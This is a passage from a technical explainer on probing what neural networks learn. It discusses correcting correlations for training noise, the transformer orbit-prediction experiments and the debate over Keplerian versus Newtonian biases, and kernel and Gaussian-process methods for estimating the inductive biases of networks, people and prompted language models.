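
Treating the two million pairs as separate observations instead would make the margins far too narrow.

This procedure accounts only for the choice of datasets. The 2,000 held-out inputs are also a sample, and the most distant pairs may all involve the same few unusual inputs, which would make the right end of the curve less certain than one would expect from the number of pairs. Neuroscientists face an equivalent problem when they want conclusions that hold for both new subjects and new stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for comparing tables of pairwise distances that account for both sources of variation. The analogous step for the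 probe would be to resample rows and columns together. An input drawn twice then forms a pair with itself at a distance of zero, and such pairs have to be left out.

### Noise from training

Two fits to the same dataset can make different predictions for the same input if their seeds differ. This noise lowers correlations. Let each prediction be the sum of a signal, which depends on the dataset, and noise, which depends on the seed. The reliability R of the prediction is the signal's share of the variance:

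R = Var(signal)/(Var(signal) + Var(noise))

If the noise at the two inputs is independent, it adds nothing to their covariance but increases both variances. The observed correlation is then

ρ_observed = ρ_signal √(R_a R_b)

With a reliability of 0.7 at both inputs, a true correlation of 1 appears as 0.7, an effect statisticians call attenuation. This could easily be mistaken for a weak bias toward the state, especially since a linear oracle with noiseless labels has no training noise. Vafa and colleagues found similar results when they used a small neural network as the oracle.

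One can measure the reliability by fitting the network to every dataset twice, with different seeds, and correlating the two predictions for the same input across datasets. Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_a R_b) undoes the attenuation. This correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and is also used in other fields. For example, *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* corrects the correlation between two sets of measurements in yeast and estimates the reliabilities from repeated measurements.

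The formula assumes independent noise, which is doubtful when both predictions come from the same fitted copy. A seed that makes one prediction too high may make all of them too high. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, errors can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, and correlated errors require a different correction. Suppose the signals at two inputs are unrelated and both reliabilities are 0.7, but the noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. Training noise alone then gives the predictions a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

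Two fits per dataset solve this problem as well. A researcher can take a from the first fit and b from the second, so that the predictions share the dataset but not the noise. In the example, the correlation drops to 0, as it should. The same trick works for distances, to which independent noise adds Var(noise_a) + Var(noise_b). If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two fits, the average of

(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

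over datasets estimates the squared distance without the noise. For inputs in nearly identical states the estimate can come out slightly negative.

Spearman's correction can be very unstable when the reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated realistic data from psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. It is safer to reduce the noise by averaging the predictions of several seeds. The average of k fits has a reliability of

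kR/(1 + (k − 1)R)

so five seeds raise a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.92, at the cost of 500 fits instead of 100. Using the extra fits for more datasets would narrow the sampling error but leave the attenuation as it was.

The corrected correlation describes the average over many seeds, but fine-tuning the network once produces a single noisy copy. If the raw correlation within a state is 0.7 and the corrected one is 1, the network's average response follows the state, but an individual copy still gives noticeably different predictions for inputs in the same state. Readers need both figures to distinguish a bias toward the wrong state from a bias toward the right one that training noise partly hides.

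## The planetary orbit experiment and the dispute over its cause

Vafa and colleagues applied the distance version of their probe to a transformer that predicts planetary orbits. They based the experiment on the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His laws also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellites. Both descriptions predict orbits well, so accurate predictions don't show which of the two a network resembles. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether models have so far made the step from predictions to a more general model, not whether they are capable of it.

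### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and one star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, listing the bodies in turn at each time step. The steps were either a week or six months apart, and a marker at the start of the sequence showed which.

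To make the task resemble next-word prediction, the researchers cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the sun). Each bin is about 0.014 AU, or two million kilometres, wide. With two coordinates per position, the training data came to 20 billion tokens. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on this data for 25 passes. They also tried continuous coordinates, but bins worked better.

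On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they account for all the variation in the positions. A high R² is easy to achieve here because planets move little between observations. Repeating the last position gives an R² of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. Squared error shows the transformer's advantage more clearly. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

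### The probe's result

For each of the probe's 100 datasets, Vafa and colleagues picked a random point in each of 100 sequences and labelled it with a linear function of the state (relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). They then computed the calibration curve from the predictions for 2,000 held-out inputs.

The resulting curve was far from the 45-degree line. The transformer made different predictions for inputs in very similar states and similar predictions for inputs in very different states.

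The curve compares distances, so this result does not prove that the predictions are unrelated to the state. Shrunken outputs and training noise can together cause both symptoms. Suppose a network's average prediction follows the state perfectly but at 0.3 times the right scale, and training noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each prediction. If the oracle's predictions for two inputs are 0.1 apart, the network's typically differ by √(0.03² + 2 × 0.2²), or about 0.28. If the oracle's are 2 apart, the network's typically differ by √(0.6² + 2 × 0.2²), or about 0.66. The first pair lies above the line and the second far below it, even though the network has the right bias.

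Correlations across datasets, corrected for training noise, would distinguish this case from a real failure to track the state, but Vafa and colleagues did not report them for the orbits. They also gave no curve for an untrained transformer, so we can't tell whether pretraining moved the network towards or away from the Newtonian state.

### Two bodies of similar mass

The positions given to the transformer contain very little information about one component of the state, the planet's mass. A planet's acceleration depends on its star's mass but not on its own, so a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit at the same speed. The planet also moves the star slightly, but no simulated planet had more than 1/500 of its star's mass. The missing information matters more for forces, which are proportional to the planet's mass, than for the probe, whose labels may barely depend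 on it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that largely removes this difficulty. They pretrained a transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies, each with a mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and recorded the positions relative to the common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to this centre, so the positions give the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their sum.

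They also made the extrapolation easier by labelling two random points in each sequence and testing the transformer on the rest of the same sequences. The labels could then convey anything that stays constant along an orbit, such as the masses. The points on the plot were still off the 45-degree line, so hidden masses cannot be the whole explanation.

### Fine-tuning on forces

For their second kind of evidence, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force and compared its outputs with the true force, instead of measuring agreement between extrapolations. They began with the planets of our solar system and gave the transformer the correct force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the force poorly at the other positions. The oracle for this task received the true state and estimated each force by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the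 most similar states. It predicted the forces well without being given Newton's formula.

A second test concerned only the strength of the force. The training data consisted of 9,000 simulated systems, plus two labelled points from each of the 1,000 test systems. To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and found these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

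| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas resembles a law of gravity, and three leave out the distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass, as in Newton's formula above, it never exceeds 0.001, so the second formula is nearly constant. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

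Vafa and colleagues call the five samples different galaxies and conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each. Their procedure does not support this conclusion. According to their appendix, the samples are random draws from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. That network computes the same function whichever points are drawn. Only the formula found by the search changed, as one would expect if no short formula fits the predictions well. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the predictions are far from Newton's law, since the search easily found that law when the oracle's predictions followed it.

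The oracle also had an easier task. It received the planet's mass, whereas the transformer had to infer its effect from the two labelled points in each test system. In addition, the strongest force can be about two billion times the weakest, because planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by a factor of 10, and the inverse squares of the orbits' sizes by a factor of about 20,000. The researchers did not rescale the forces within each system, and they trained the transformer to minimise squared error, which depends almost entirely on the strongest forces. A transformer could predict those accurately and still be wrong by a factor of 100 for a typical planet. The oracle avoids this problem because it averages the labels of similar states. Fitting the logarithm of the force would have made the comparison fairer.

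The transformer for two bodies of similar mass did no better, although its inputs reveal both masses. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). But the forces in that experiment still vary by a factor of around 200 million, so it has the same problem of scale.

### The test of language models

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had to fill in missing force values for five solar systems in the prompting experiment. The prompt described the model as a physics expert and the planet as orbiting a sun at the origin.

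A model that applied the inverse-square law could have filled in a whole sequence from one known value, because distance is the only quantity in the law that changes along an orbit. In the example Vafa and colleagues print, the value at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance there is 728.3, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing value should be 0.0212/656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

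Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the transformer, but Vafa and colleagues caution that this may be because they tested fewer solar systems. The experiment dates from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about current models, because nobody appears to have published a repeat with later ones.

### Bins, noise and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the transformer's design. They trained new transformers on simulated orbits, with one time interval instead of two, and made three changes.

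The first concerns the bins, each of which is a separate token. The network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover locations in space from the network's representation of the bins, the R² was only about 0.86. In a simpler experiment with points on a sine wave, they compared vocabularies of 128 and 7,000 bins. The smaller vocabulary produced a better map when the networks had only 10,000 training tokens. Between one million and 100 million tokens, the map with 7,000 bins kept improving, while the one with 128 hardly changed.

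An R² of 0.86 does not show how much harm the bins do. A network could arrange its bins along a curve, with every bin next to its neighbours, and a linear formula would still fit imperfectly. The original transformer also predicted positions very accurately, which would be difficult if it did not represent which bins are close together.

Continuous coordinates remove the need to learn a map, but they can make long predictions unstable. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, they could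 do worse than bins when there was plenty of data, which probably explains why bins had worked better for Vafa and colleagues.

The third change limits how much of the past the network can use. Liu and colleagues trained linear predictors to estimate the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activations. They described the shape by the ellipse's long and short half-axes and a vector pointing along the long one. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

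| Positions available to the network | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with a context of 100 positions Keplerian and the one with a context of two positions Newtonian. As the context grew from two positions to 100, the ellipse became steadily easier to read from the network, and the force became steadily harder to read. The Keplerian network also made more accurate long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its being more robust to noise.

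Newton's second law suggests why a short context favours forces. For small time steps of length Δt, the next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt²

where aₜ is the planet's acceleration. A network that receives only xₜ and xₜ₋₁ has to compute the acceleration in some form. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

But the same equation also makes the high R² for force less surprising. It can be rearranged as

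aₜ = (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt²

If a linear formula can recover the last two positions and the predicted next one from some layer, another can recover the acceleration from that layer, however the network arrived at its prediction. So for a network that predicts accurately from two positions, an R² close to 1 could be little more than a consequence of that accuracy.

Two positions would also be too little context for the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated. They give a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star, which varied tenfold, so a network would need at least three. The bins also make acceleration hard to detect at weekly intervals. Earth's weekly displacement changes by about 0.0145 AU from one week to the next, roughly the width of one bin, and Jupiter's changes by about 1/27 of a bin. To detect such a small acceleration, a network has to combine many observations, which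 favours fitting a curve over calculating a force at each step.

### Would a Keplerian network fail the probe?

Liu and colleagues read the activations of trained networks but did not rerun the inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes networks on small new datasets and compares their extrapolations. It is therefore unknown whether their Newtonian network would extrapolate from the Newtonian state when it adapts to a new task.

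Their evidence for ellipses also comes from networks with continuous coordinates, not from the original transformer. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu nevertheless says that Vafa and colleagues' transformer learned Kepler's laws, but acknowledges that the post skips the details of the bins.

If the original transformer has a Keplerian bias, the bias could explain the probe's result. For a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa. The two descriptions therefore sort inputs into the same states, so R-IB and D-IB, which depend only on whether states are equal, could not distinguish them. The orbit version of the probe can, because its labels are linear functions of position, velocity and mass.

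When a planet moves to the opposite point of a circular orbit, its position and velocity are reversed, but the orbit's shape and size stay the same. A network that bases its predictions mainly on the orbit's shape and size would give similar outputs for the two points, while the oracle's outputs would usually be far apart.

The opposite error can also occur, because nearly identical states may belong to quite different ellipses. If a planet's closest approach to its star is 1 AU and the long half-axis of its orbit is 2 AU, raising its speed at that point by about 3% lengthens the half-axis to 2.5 AU. A Keplerian network might make noticeably different predictions for two states that the oracle treats as almost the same. Vafa and colleagues reported both errors.

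A researcher could easily test this explanation by keeping the original transformer and procedure but making the labels linear functions of the ellipse's parameters, for both the transformer and the oracle. If the transformer has a Keplerian bias, its curve should move closer to the 45-degree line. Running both kinds of label on networks with context lengths of two and 100 positions would also show whether the quantities that Liu and colleagues read from the activations determine how the networks extrapolate. Nobody appears to have published either experiment, and Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied.

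The two positions overlap. Liu argues that different world models can explain the same observations equally well, much as people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. Orbit prediction is a single task, and Kepler's approach is good enough for it. To get networks to learn Newton's laws, Liu suggests training them on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse fails. In the interview with MIT, Vafa likewise said that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on one task, but that only Newton's ideas generalised to new tasks. Evidence of a Keplerian bias would therefore support the original claim that the transformer's bias is not towards Newtonian mechanics, but undermine the further claim that the transformer had learned only a patchwork of heuristics.

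### Other evidence about forces

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame fine-tuning. When they read force predictions linearly from the frozen transformer, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true forces, but after full fine-tuning the correlation was only 0.05. The 0.91 correlation is also evidence against the claim in the abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that learning is impossible without that paper's three changes, at least if approximate knowledge of the force counts as learning.

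In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long context but changed other parts of the design. They pretrained transformers about as large as the original on only 100,000 systems, then fine-tuned each one on forces, with 25 labels per orbit, for eight planets at two time intervals. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

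A plain transformer averaged 0.337. The best version averaged 0.544, which corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. This version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and an additional training objective taught it how its representation of a body should change as the body moves. Force predictions can therefore improve without removing the bins, although they were still poor. The comparison rests on a single pretraining run, and the star in the test orbits was about 100 times as heavy as any in the pretraining data.

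Christou and colleagues also tried to read acceleration linearly from frozen transformers, as Internò and colleagues had done with force, but with much less success. For all four versions they tested, the squared error was only about 1% lower than if they had always predicted zero. One of these versions made the most accurate orbit forecasts in their main comparison, so better forecasts did not make the acceleration easier to read. Christou and colleagues used a much smaller training set, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

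The direction scores also need a baseline. On one orbit that Christou and colleagues examined more closely, they replaced all of a network's predicted forces with their average, and the cosine rose from 0.373 to 0.388. A constant direction can score much higher on slow orbits. Neptune travels only about 20 degrees around the sun in the roughly nine years covered by the sequences with the shorter interval, so a constant force in the right direction would have an average cosine of about 0.99.

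## What the correlations recover when the learner is a kernel method

Nobody knows the true inductive bias of most neural networks, so measured correlations can't be checked against it. In kernel regression, however, the user specifies the bias in advance as a function called a kernel, and a short calculation gives the correlations between the learner's predictions. These correlations depend on the kernel, but also on how closely the learner fits its data and how the experimenter chose the labels.

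### Kernel regression and Gaussian processes

A kernel k assigns to every pair of inputs x and x′ a number k(x, x′) that determines how strongly the learner ties its predictions at x and x′ together. For the walker on a line, k could be 1 for two sequences that end at the same position and 0 for all other pairs. It could instead depend on whether the two sequences have the same last move.

Let X be the labelled inputs in a dataset D, and y their labels. Kernel regression predicts

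m_D(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each labelled input, K is the table of kernel values among the labelled inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ is the regularisation strength. A larger λ loosens the fit to the labels and moves predictions closer to zero. With a single labelled input x₁ and k(x₁, x₁) = 1, the formula becomes k(x, x₁)y₁/(1 + λ). If y₁ = 2 and k(x, x₁) = 0.5, the prediction at x is 1 when λ = 0 and 0.5 when λ = 1.

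A Gaussian process leads to the same formula. It is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariance k. This distribution is the prior, and conditioning it on noisy labels gives the posterior, a distribution over the functions that remain plausible. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, the posterior mean equals the kernel regression prediction, a result that goes back to 1970. The noise variance plays the role of λ.

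### When fine-tuning resembles kernel regression

A network's prediction f(x; θ) depends on its weights θ. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the change in a prediction is roughly the change in the weights multiplied by the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. A training step on an example x′ then moves the prediction at x by an amount proportional to

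k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel. Fine-tuning approximates kernel regression with this kernel if the predictions change almost linearly with the weights and the gradients stay nearly the same throughout training.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested these conditions on RoBERTa-base, an older language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Each input came with a template such as "It was ___", and the model had to fill the gap with a word that stood for the class, such as "great" or "terrible".

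Kernel regression consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on eight of those the fine-tuning met both conditions, by thresholds that the researchers set by hand. With 16 examples per class, kernel regression classified the sentiment of sentences in one collection with 88.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. On a task that sorted questions by type, where the template was only a colon, kernel regression reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the new task resembles pretraining, since a model that can almost solve the task already has to change very little.

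This explanation gives little reason to expect kernel behaviour in the inductive bias probe, because assigning a random label to each of the walker's positions is not a version of predicting the next move.

Pretraining can also determine whether a kernel describes fine-tuning at all. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies very simple networks that compute a linear function, with each coefficient built from products of weights in two layers. In the lazy regime, the features stay fixed and fine-tuning is kernel regression, with a kernel that may depend on pretraining. The paper's formula implies, for example, that a feature with a coefficient of 1 after pretraining can have three times the weight in the kernel of a feature that pretraining did not use. In the rich regime, the features change during fine-tuning, the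 network favours functions that use few of them, and no fixed kernel describes the result.

Kernel regression is linear in the labels, so a researcher can check which case applies by fine-tuning the network separately on labels y, y′ and y + y′, with the same inputs. The researcher then subtracts the network's original predictions from each set of new ones. If the changes for y and y′ don't add up to the change for y + y′, the formulas below do not hold for that network.

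### Independent labels square the weights

Suppose every label is random and independent of the others, with mean 0 and variance 1, while the labelled inputs stay the same. The prediction is a fixed set of weights times y, so the covariance of two predictions across datasets is

Cov(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻²k(X, x′)

Under strong regularisation, λ is much larger than anything in K, so (K + λI)⁻² is close to I/λ². The covariance becomes

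(1/λ²) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)k(xᵢ, x′)

The correlations recover the kernel applied twice, once from x to a labelled example and once from that example to x′. Two predictions vary together when the same examples influence both. That can happen even if k(x, x′) is zero, as long as x and x′ both have nonzero kernel values with the same labelled example.

Early stopping has the same effect. If the predictions start at zero, one step of training on squared error moves them to a multiple of Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ, which is also the kernel regression prediction for a large λ.

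The effect on the measured bias is clearest if we split the kernel into patterns. Any kernel of the usual kind can be written as

k(x, x′) = Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′)

where each φⱼ is a pattern of outputs over the inputs, unrelated to the other patterns, and the weight aⱼ measures how strongly the learner prefers functions that contain it. Applying the kernel twice leaves the patterns alone and squares the weights. A preference of 4 to 1 between two patterns shows up in the covariances as 16 to 1.

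Take two labelled inputs, x₁ and x₂, with k(x₁, x₁) = k(x₂, x₂) = 2.5 and k(x₁, x₂) = 1.5. There are two patterns. Outputs that are equal at both inputs have a weight of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and outputs that are opposite have a weight of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Let a and b be held-out inputs that the kernel treats exactly like x₁ and x₂. The kernel's own correlation between them is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The predictions vary in the two patterns in the ratio (4/(4 + λ))² to (1/(1 + λ))², which gives these results:

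| Regularisation λ | Equal to opposite pattern | Correlation of predictions at a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9.9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| Very large | 16 to 1 | 0.88 |

Every row uses the same kernel. With no regularisation, the learner reproduces its labels exactly, so its predictions are independent because the labels are. The measured correlation equals the kernel's only at λ = 2.

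The number of examples matters as well. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived approximate formulas for labelled inputs drawn at random. On average the learner recovers a share

Lⱼ = aⱼ/(aⱼ + κ)

of pattern j. The quantity κ acts as the effective regularisation and falls as the number of examples n grows. With λ = 0, the shares of all the patterns add up to n exactly, so learning one pattern better means learning others worse. Simon and colleagues call this a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are pure noise, the variance of the predictions in each pattern is proportional to Lⱼ².

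For a kernel with 20 patterns of weight 4, 100 patterns of weight 1 and no explicit regularisation, solving for κ shows that the 4 to 1 preference appears as about 11.5 to 1 with ten examples, 4 to 1 with 47 and 1.4 to 1 with 100. Small datasets therefore reveal the bias but exaggerate it.

For any λ or κ above zero, a pattern with a higher weight still has a higher variance. With independent labels, a researcher can therefore use the covariances to identify the patterns and rank them by weight, if there are enough datasets and the held-out inputs are representative of the labelled ones. The square root of the covariance matrix is proportional to the kernel only under strong regularisation, and a researcher who has fine-tuned a network doesn't know the equivalent λ.

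### When the labels have a structure of their own

The small datasets of Vafa and colleagues are consistent with the postulated world model, so their labels are not independent. Let S be the covariance matrix of the labels. The formula becomes

Cov(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹S(K + λI)⁻¹k(X, x′)

The measured covariance is a product of the learner's kernel and S, which the experimenter determines. If a coin toss assigns each state a label of +1 or −1, Sᵢⱼ is 1 when examples i and j share a state and 0 otherwise. In the orbit experiment, S depends on the Newtonian state.

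The two-input example shows how S can hide the learner's bias. The next table compares the learner above, which prefers equal outputs by 4 to 1, with a learner that has no preference and one that prefers opposite outputs by 4 to 1. The labels of x₁ and x₂ are either independent or have a correlation of 0.6. Each entry is the correlation between the predictions at a and b.

| Learner's preference | Independent labels, strong regularisation | Independent labels, none | Correlated labels, strong regularisation | Correlated labels, none |
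|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | 0.88 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opposite outputs | −0.88 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last column, all three learners have the same correlation as the labels. Even under strong regularisation, the learner with no preference has a correlation of 0.6 that comes entirely from the experimenter. If x₁ and x₂ were in the same state and always had the same label, every entry for that kind of label would be 1.

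In this example each held-out input has a labelled twin, which makes the effect as large as possible. For inputs without one, it helps to rewrite the formula. Let W_s(x) be the total weight that the prediction at x places on labelled examples in state s. With one random label per state,

Cov(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) = Σ_s W_s(x)W_s(x′)

Two predictions therefore vary together if both rely on examples from the same states, even if they don't rely on any of the same examples.

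Suppose a learner copies the label of the most similar labelled walk, with similarity measured by surface features such as the number of moves to the right. On the line with five positions, suppose this nearest example ends at the same position as the held-out walk 80% of the time and at each of the other four positions 5% of the time. If the nearest examples for two held-out walks are independent, the covariance is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65 when the walks end at the same position and 2 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05² = 0.09 when they end at different positions. This learner has an R-IB of 0.65 and a D-IB of 0.91, slightly better than the pretrained Mamba-2's 0.617 and 0.864, although it never computes the walker's position.

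When each labelled walk gets its own random label, the predictions for two held-out walks match reliably only if the learner copies the label of the same example for both. With about 20 examples per position, all equally likely to be the nearest, the covariance within a position falls from 0.65 to about 0.03.

The higher figure is valid, because this learner does extrapolate mostly by position when the data follow the position, and that is what the probe is meant to measure. But the figure depends on the number of examples at each position and their labels, as well as on which walks the learner treats alike. The oracle does not correct for this, because it receives the same labels. Rerunning the probe with an independent label for every example would show how much of the agreement remains without S.

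### Predictions are not draws from a prior

The kernel is the covariance of functions drawn from the learner's Gaussian process prior, before it has any data. The covariance of the fitted copies differs from the kernel because each copy's prediction is an average over all the functions that remain plausible after the data, and averaging removes whatever the data leave undetermined. For example, at an input x whose kernel value with every training example is zero, draws from the prior have variance k(x, x), while the mean prediction is zero for every dataset.

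A special case shows exactly what is missing. Suppose the experimenter draws each dataset from the learner's own prior and adds noise with variance λ, so that S = K + λI. One of the two inverses then cancels, which leaves

Cov(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹k(X, x′)

This equals k(x, x′) minus the posterior covariance, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. If the learner answered with a random draw from its posterior instead of the mean, the draws would add the posterior covariance back, and the total would be exactly k(x, x′). But the experimenter would have to generate the labels from the kernel that the experiment is meant to find.

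Draws and predictions can also differ in smoothness. Kanagawa and colleagues review a result for kernels with infinitely many patterns. With probability one, a function drawn from the prior lies outside the space of functions that the corresponding kernel regression can return, and is slightly rougher than the functions in that space.

### Fitting a kernel to human extrapolations

A researcher can search for the kernel that makes a learner's extrapolations most probable, instead of computing covariances and interpreting them. Wilson and colleagues did this for people. They assumed that each answer is a draw from the person's posterior, citing evidence that human judgments often resemble such draws. They maximised the probability of the answers given the part of the curve that the person saw. This deals with the problem of S because it accounts for the data explicitly instead of averaging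 over them.

This method can recover the kernel only if the learner's answers are draws from its posterior. A learner that reports its posterior mean gives the same answer every time it sees the same data, so its answers have no covariance from which to estimate the kernel. For the same reason, Wilson and colleagues criticise earlier studies for averaging people's answers before analysing them, which removes the structure that identifies the kernel.

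In one experiment, 20 people extrapolated six curves, the last of which was the same as the first. The curves came from a kernel whose correlations fade slowly with distance. The kernel fitted to people's first answers also had long-range correlations, but a large variance. By the sixth curve, people's answers varied less and the estimated variance was more accurate, although the long-range correlations were still too strong. The fitted kernel therefore describes people's bias at one point in the experiment, after the curves they have already seen.

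When Wilson and colleagues generated data from a Gaussian process with a known length scale (the distance over which its values stay correlated), the length scale that maximized the likelihood was too long on average. Fitting by likelihood can therefore make a learner seem to prefer smoother functions than it does.

### Fitting a kernel to neural networks

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, fitted kernels to ordinary feed-forward networks. They trained networks with different seeds on different datasets, recorded each one's predictions g on further inputs, and chose the kernel parameters that maximised the product over all networks and datasets of

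P(g(X_eval) | X_eval)

where X_eval stands for those further inputs. Unlike the probability that Wilson and colleagues used, this one is not conditional on the training data. It treats the predictions as draws from a Gaussian process, so for trained networks the fitted kernel describes the learner and the datasets together.

Untrained networks have not been fitted to labels, so labels cannot cause confusion. Li and colleagues fitted kernels to groups of 50 random networks with between 16 and 512 layers. In very deep networks the covariance dropped sharply with distance, so the outputs at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated. This happened at 256 layers in ReLU networks and at 512 in those with sine activations.

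A second experiment followed 20 ReLU networks as they learned sums of sine waves with ten frequencies. Early in training, the fitted kernel contained only low frequencies, and later it also contained high ones. This matches the known tendency of such networks to learn low frequencies first. It also fits the formula with S, in which the learner's own weights dominate the covariance after a few training steps, and the covariance approaches that of the targets after many. A kernel fitted only at the end would mostly have shown which frequencies the researchers had put into the data.

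Li and colleagues also used the mixture. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on validation data, then compared the length scales the two kernels assigned to each input variable. The more similar the length scales were, the smaller the gap between test and training error tended to be, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.86 across types of network. In a larger test with 32 network designs, the relationship held for five of seven datasets.

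### Large language models that learn functions from a prompt

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, applied kernel fitting to prompted language models. They drew functions from Gaussian processes with known kernels and listed up to 49 noisy examples in a prompt. The model had to predict the output for one more input, replying with only a number. The main models were three versions of Qwen-3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

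The researchers drew functions from the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces functions that are jagged everywhere, and the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth ones. They drew 200 functions for each combination of kernel, length scale (1 or 8), and number of input variables (one to four).

As the number of examples grew, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel. Their errors were well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest example. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

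To find the models' bias, Akata and colleagues gave the same examples to Gaussian processes with various kernels. Each one produces a normal distribution for the next output, with mean μ and variance v, and a prediction ŷ has the log-likelihood

−½ log(2πv) − (ŷ − μ)²/(2v)

The kernel with the highest average was meant to approximate the model's bias. For functions of one variable, all three models' answers were most likely under the Matérn ½ kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, regardless of which kernel had generated the functions. Taken at face value, this means the models are biased toward rough functions, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones.

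But when the researchers ran the same analysis on only the mean predictions of Gaussian processes, it failed to recover the processes' kernels. Even when a process with a squared exponential kernel predicted functions drawn from that kernel, its predictions came out as more likely under Matérn ½. Akata and colleagues attribute this to variance, since rough kernels produce wider distributions, which assign higher likelihood to predictions far from the mean.

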